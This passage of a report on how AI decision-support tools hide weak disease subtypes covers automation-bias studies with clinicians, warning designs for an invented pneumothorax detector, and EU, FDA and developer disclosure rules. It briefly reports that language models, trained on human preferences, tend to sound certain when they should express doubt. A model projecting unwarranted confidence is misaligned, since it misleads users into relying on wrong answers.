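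But recognising a doubtful answer didn't help participants find a better one. They answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and honest wording didn't make their answers more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, whereas a doctor who doubts an answer can examine the patient or order another scan.

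Language models also seem unlikely to express doubt, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025). This may be because developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. Users may then take the lack of doubt as a sign that an answer is reliable.

### Trials with clinicians

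Doctors have more expertise than online workers, but wrong advice still affects them. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

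One remedy is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Simulations of this approach usually assume that when a prediction is withheld, doctors decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

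Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message contained no opinion about the patient. The results below cover only the conditions for which the second group saw the message.

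| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed needed treatment as often as when shown the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

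The cases without AI always came first, which may have affected the results. The system also used the correct diagnoses to choose what to withhold, which no real system could do. The result is still a serious problem for any plan to have a detector abstain on untreated pneumothoraces, because doctors would miss more of these cases if the message made them less likely than usual to suspect a pneumothorax.

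*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined how displaying an AI's confidence affected people diagnosing breast cancer. When the system displayed low confidence, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer, but their performance did not change significantly, perhaps because they rejected right answers along with wrong ones. Displaying high confidence slightly lowered their performance.

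General education about AI may not be enough either. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qazi and others in which training in AI literacy did not eliminate doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice from a language model.

Faulty labels can distort any of these measurements. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports an experiment in which 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that was right 70% of the time by the public dataset's labels. By those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of three radiologists and trainees judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, scored by the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. If an AI and the labels miss the same subtype,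 a person who correctly overrides the AI is marked wrong, so a warning that helps people catch the AI's errors can appear to lower their accuracy.

### Whether frequent warnings backfire

People may stop reading warnings that appear too often, or start to distrust correct answers as well. Cabrera and colleagues limited their messages to a few subtypes partly because earlier research had found that people ignore constant alerts. The messages appeared on a third of the items and did not significantly change how much participants trusted the AI or wanted to use it again. If anything, participants seemed to rely on the AI slightly more on the items without messages. But the session lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would ignore the messages after months of use.

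Some evidence supports the second worry. The low confidence scores in the breast cancer study reduced agreement without improving performance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites experiments with second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

The usefulness of warnings depends largely on their accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models' confidence typically separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of 0.70–0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can lower its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers. If the model flagged all the answers it would have withheld, it would flag more than 60 out of every 100, and over 60% of the flagged answers would be right. Users could reasonably start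 to ignore such flags. None of these experiments varied the number of warnings while keeping their accuracy the same, so they can't show how many warnings are too many.

### Three messages for one X-ray

Suppose a detector finds 98% of pneumothoraces in patients with a chest drain and 40% in patients without one. It finds nothing on an X-ray of a patient without a drain. The hospital could warn the doctor in three ways:

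| Form | Invented message |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "This software can make mistakes. Check every image." |
| Named subtype, in the instructions | "This software finds 98% of pneumothoraces in patients with a chest drain, but only 40% in patients without one." |
| Flag on this X-ray | "No pneumothorax found, but there is no chest drain. The software often misses pneumothoraces in such patients. This is not evidence that the lung is normal." |

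The disclaimer is true of every X-ray, so it gives the doctor no reason to look harder at this one. Participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study had similarly general information. They knew that the AI was 90% accurate overall, and they still followed its wrong answers on woodpeckers.

The second message states where the boundary is, and a drain is easy to see, so the doctor can tell which figure applies. But the doctor has to remember the message while reading the X-ray. The traffic-light experiment suggests that teaching such rules can help, though its participants began the task soon after training.

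The flag appears when the doctor needs it, as the messages in Cabrera and colleagues' study did. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have read "defers to you" as reassurance. The flag's last sentence is meant to prevent that, but nobody has tested whether such a sentence works.

The flag could also appear far too often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients without a drain have a pneumothorax, and the detector finds 8 and misses 12. If it also raises false alarms for 5% of the other 980, it finds nothing on 943 X-rays, and the flag appears on all of them. Only one flag in 79 marks a missed pneumothorax, although the detector misses 60% of cases. Under the rule that compares the harm of an error with the effort of a check, these flags would not be worthwhile if a miss were 50 times as bad as a check.

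The hospital could instead show the flag only for patients with sudden chest pain or breathlessness. If 20% of those patients had a pneumothorax, about one flag in seven would mark a missed case, and checking the flags would easily be worthwhile. For patients without those symptoms, the doctor would see no flag and would still need to know about the weak subtype from the instructions.

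## What laws, product labels and developer guidelines ask for

A hospital can warn its doctors about how a detector performs on untreated pneumothoraces only if somebody has tested it on such cases. European Union law covers what the makers of such systems must tell their customers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted advice on the same subject. AI companies also have guidelines for how their language models should express doubt.

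### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI for hiring, education and policing. Under Article 13, the *provider* (the company that develops the system) must give the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, three of the required items could cover a hidden competence boundary:

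- "when appropriate", performance on the specific people or groups the system is meant for
- "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect its accuracy
- "known or foreseeable" circumstances of use that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights

Article 13 mentions neither disease subtypes nor any specific demographic group. Patients with an untreated pneumothorax are arguably a group of people, but a provider could reply that Article 13 means groups such as women or older patients, or that separate results for patients without a drain are not "appropriate".

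Providers may find the item on risks harder to avoid than the item on accuracy. A missed pneumothorax endangers a patient's health, and the word "or" in the risk item suggests that providers must disclose a risk they could have foreseen, even if they never tested for it. The accuracy item uses "and" instead, which, read literally, would let a provider leave out a weakness it had never looked for. Researchers described the problem with chest drains in 2019, so a company selling a pneumothorax detector today could hardly call it unforeseeable.

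Article 13 requires the information to be complete and correct, but it sets no minimum number of test cases and doesn't mention confidence intervals. It also covers only what the provider tells the hospital, so whether the doctor reading the X-ray sees the information depends on the hospital.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the maker of an X-ray detector probably has until then.

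### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific than Article 13, but it is only advice. It recommends what companies should submit to sell an AI device in the United States, and they can take a different approach if it meets the legal requirements.

The FDA recommends that a device's label report how well the device works for important subgroups, with a confidence interval for every estimate. The FDA's examples of what can define a subgroup include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital location and scanning equipment. If a device can run at different thresholds, the label should give subgroup results for each one where applicable. Such results would have been useful for the hip fracture network, whose weakness on cervical fractures depended at least partly on the threshold.

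In the draft, the FDA also warns that users may not be able to tell how a device performs on different disease subtypes, and that a model that has learned a spurious cue may do worse on some of them. It wants companies to plan their subgroup analysis in advance and to include "disease variables" along with demographic groups.

However, the company still chooses which variables to test. It could divide pneumothoraces by size, find similar results for large and small ones, and never compare cases with and without chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies list the subtypes for each task, which would give companies less freedom to choose convenient ones.

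Labels should also describe "all known limitations". The FDA gives the example of a device whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. It says users may benefit from knowing this when the device suggests that rare form as a diagnosis. But if a patient has the rare form and the device doesn't suggest it, the failure is silent, because the doctor would have no particular reason to think of the limitation.

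An on-screen warning could help, and the FDA notes that companies can use screens and alerts to give users information when they need it. For devices that help doctors read images, the main test usually compares doctors working with and without the device. Such a study could show whether doctors catch the untreated pneumothoraces that the detector misses, if it included enough of these cases.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

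The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as "competency-based". If each competency is as broad as reading chest X-rays, a device could pass the test and still perform poorly on one subtype of case.

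### What studies and labels report

Published studies of medical AI products rarely report separate results even for men and women. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of those studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77, covering 52 products, also reported how the product performed for such groups.

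| Patients grouped by | Studies that gave the number in each group | Of these, studies that also gave results for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely to do so as others, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. More than half of the products had only one study.

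To show what an overall result can hide, Walston and colleagues calculated the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If every missed case was a woman, sensitivity for women would be 66%. This is a worst case, not an estimate, and the calculation should use women's share of the patients who have the disease, not of all patients. The lower limit falls quickly as groups get smaller, and is 2% for the invented detector's rare subtype.

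Many studies are also too small to compare groups. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 139 people with the disease in each group. By this standard, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare men with women. Testing a rare disease subtype would take a far larger dataset.

The review is limited because one author designed and carried it out, its search ended in November 2024, and it counted only demographic groups. It therefore doesn't measure how often studies report results by disease subtype. The invented detector, for example, could work equally well for men and women and still miss most untreated pneumothoraces in both.

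Labels may be no better than studies. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of products approved in Japan and found none that gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) reported differences between scanner brands. One of them, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. A hospital with a GE scanner could use that information without classifying its patients, so equipment is an easy place for disclosure to start.

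### Guidelines for language models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. In the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take particular care when a mistake could cause serious harm. Models were to use ordinary language instead of percentages by default. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and to know the limits of its expertise.

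These instructions apply to the answer a model is giving. Neither the 2025 editions nor the January constitution requires the model or the company to state in advance how accurate the model is on each subtype. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would warn users about a weak subtype only if its confidence dropped on that subtype.

Companies publish some results by kind of question in *system cards*, the reports on testing that accompany new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave separate scores on a test of social bias for questions with enough information to answer and questions without it. This division within one task can show whether a model guesses when it should say that it can't tell. But the test's questions were already labeled this way, so OpenAI did not have to search for a subtype.

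### Google DeepMind's ability profiles

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a standard way to publish a model's strengths and weaknesses. They present the proposal as their own opinion, not company policy.

They first choose a list of abilities. For each one, they take the model's score, subtract the average human score, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. A result of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. They suggest limiting results to between −3 and +3 so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The set of results is the model's *jaggedness profile*, and their standard deviation is its *jaggedness index*.

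They give an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME score | ARC-AGI-1 score | AIME, relative to people | ARC-AGI-1, relative to people | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person tested | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
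| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two abilities, the index is half the distance between them. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the maths. Both models are now old, and the example only illustrates the method.

The index measures how much a model's pattern of abilities differs from people's, not how often it fails. A model with perfect scores on both tests would be at +2.50 for maths and +1.57 for puzzles, so its index would still be 0.47. A model that was equally far below people at everything would have an index of zero. The maths and puzzle results also aren't fully comparable, because only the maths baseline comes from people with expert ability.

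The profile tells a user more than the index does, but its categories are too broad to show a boundary within one task. Morris and colleagues like lists based on theories of human intelligence partly because these have only about 10 to 20 main categories, few enough to show users quickly. They also consider lists of practical skills, such as one with 232 work activities and another with about 14,000 skills, which they think may be too many to measure and interpret.

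GLM-4.6V-Flash, one of the models Kim and Moon tested, averaged about 75% on questions about images but scored 52% on visual maths. A profile with a single entry for answering questions about images would show only the average.

The formula allows a developer to use narrower categories. The maker of a pneumothorax detector could publish a profile with separate entries for patients with and without drains. But comparing the detector with people could make a dangerous weakness look normal. Suppose it finds 40% of untreated pneumothoraces, and radiologists find 45% on average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The detector would score −0.5, which looks like a slight weakness, although it misses most of these patients. The profile would need to show the 40% as well.

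Morris and colleagues want developers to include profiles in their models' documentation. They also suggest that a model could decline a request in a weak area and recommend a different model, or answer with a caveat. They accept that profiles might confuse users, and that results for a model alone may differ from those for a finished product with its own tools and interface. Narrower categories would probably make both problems worse, because users would have more figures to read and developers would have more to update whenever the product changed.

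### Who should disclose a weakness

The developer is in the best position to test for weak subtypes before anybody relies on the system. It knows what was in the training data, and it can collect rare cases from many hospitals and spread the cost of testing across its customers. Both the AI Act and the FDA's draft make the developer mainly responsible for this information.

The difficulty is that a developer may lose sales by publishing a bad result. If it has to disclose only known limitations, it also has a reason not to look for others. One remedy would be to make the label list every important subtype, including those the developer hasn't tested:

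| Type of pneumothorax (invented label) | Cases tested | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 950 | 98% (97% to 99%) |
| Without a chest drain | 50 | 40% (28% to 54%) |
| In newborn babies | 0 | Not tested |

A hospital that treats newborns would then know it had no evidence of how the system performs on them. Someone other than the developer would have to write the list of subtypes, because the developer could leave out the awkward ones.

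The hospital has information that the developer lacks. It knows which patients it treats and which scanners it uses, and it may later learn which diagnoses were wrong. It also controls whether doctors see a warning. Kelly and colleagues, for example, discovered the jump in breast screening recalls by running the system on new patients at the screening services. A law firm can see which kinds of questions its staff ask a language model.

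But most hospitals see too few cases of a rare subtype to test a system on it by themselves. Walston and colleagues suggest that hospitals could work with manufacturers and patient groups, or through networks of testing laboratories. A hospital would do better to check the developer's figures on its own common cases, report failures, and share its rare cases with others than to repeat the whole test.

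Of the three, only the model handles every case as it arrives, so it could in principle warn users about a subtype that nobody has listed. But the open models' forecasts in Kim and Moon's tests were too poor to rely on. A company also can't pass its responsibility to a model, because a model can't pay compensation or withdraw itself from sale.

A flag based on the developer's own test results, like the one for X-rays without a chest drain, would be more reliable because the system would only need to check for a drain, not identify where it performs poorly. For subtypes that are harder to recognise, the developer would have to test the warning as carefully as the detector.
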